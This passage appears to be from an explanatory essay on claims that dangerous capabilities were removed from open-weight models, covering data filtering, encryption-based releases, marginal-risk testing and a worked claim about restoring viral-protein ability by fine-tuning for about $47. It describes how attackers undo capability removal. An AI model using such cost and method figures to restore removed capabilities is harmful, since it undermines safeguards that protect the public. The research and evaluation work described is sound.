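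Cryptography and special hardware could in principle let people hold a copy of a model without being able to change it. With homomorphic encryption, a computer can run a model on encrypted data without decrypting it, and the developer could keep the sole ability to prepare inputs. Casper and colleagues report that existing systems can handle only models with tens of millions of parameters, so Inkling is more than ten thousand times too large. Another approach ties a model to secure chips, which many users don't have. Both methods would make a removal claim easier to keep, but Casper and colleagues point out that these would not be open-weight releases in the usual sense, because users couldn't run the full model independently.

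Developers can measure a release's marginal risk, meaning the harm it adds to what is already possible, with tests they already run. Judging releases this way also avoids blocking a useful model over a capability that anyone can download. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge the main weakness, which is that a series of releases can each add too little risk to worry about but together bring open models to a dangerous level. If ten successive releases each raise the best open score by three points, the total rise is 30 points, and no single developer is responsible for more than a tenth of it. Wallace and colleagues recommend considering absolute risk as well.

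### A claim that a developer could defend

Developers can still make true claims about removal if the claims aren't absolute. Casper, one of the lead researchers on the filtering work by O'Brien and colleagues, said in a University of Oxford (2025) announcement that the model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". The paper makes the narrower claim that the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of fine-tuning. An attack that succeeds at 20,000 steps would refute Casper's statement but not the paper's claim.

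The protein experiments by Maiwald and colleagues provide enough detail to write out a full claim, because they continued the attack until it worked. A developer who released their largest filtered model could say:

The developer left viral proteins out of this model's pretraining data. In 2026 tests, an attacker with the weights and the missing sequences used full fine-tuning to teach the model to fill in hidden letters in viral proteins. The model still did worse than an unfiltered model of the same size after 3,000 steps, but it had caught up by 5,000. The first 3,000 steps took 0.79 billion tokens and 14 exaFLOPs, or about $47 at $4 per H100-hour, not counting the cost of data. Restoring this ability took at most 0.42 percent of the compute of training from random weights. These figures come from one run at one set of training settings and don't cover other fine-tuning methods, weights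 rewritten to train faster, or attacks published later.

The claim is limited to one task because the result depends on the task. Restoring the same model's ability to rank mutations cost about $16 to $24, so it would be false to say that restoring "viral capability" in general costs $47. The claim reports the successful attack as well as the failed one so that readers don't assume the model would have resisted much longer. It also separates what the developer did to the training data from what an attacker can do afterwards, so the statement about the data stays true however cheap the attack becomes.

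Before relying on the removal claim, a reader would also want to know that anyone can download ESM-2, which already offers similar performance on viral proteins. The filtering therefore doesn't keep the ability from anyone. Cheaper chips alone would also cut the attack's cost from $47 to $10 in about four years, and a better attack could get there sooner. Because the price will go out of date, the developer should set a date for repeating the tests and say who will run them.

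Written this way, the claim would reassure almost nobody about a determined attacker, since $1 million is more than 20,000 times the $47 budget in the test. To make the same claim for $1 million, a developer would need a model that withstands that much training under a wide range of methods, including attacks by people who know the defence. To claim that the model withstands every attack in a family, and not only the ones tested, the developer would also need a proof.
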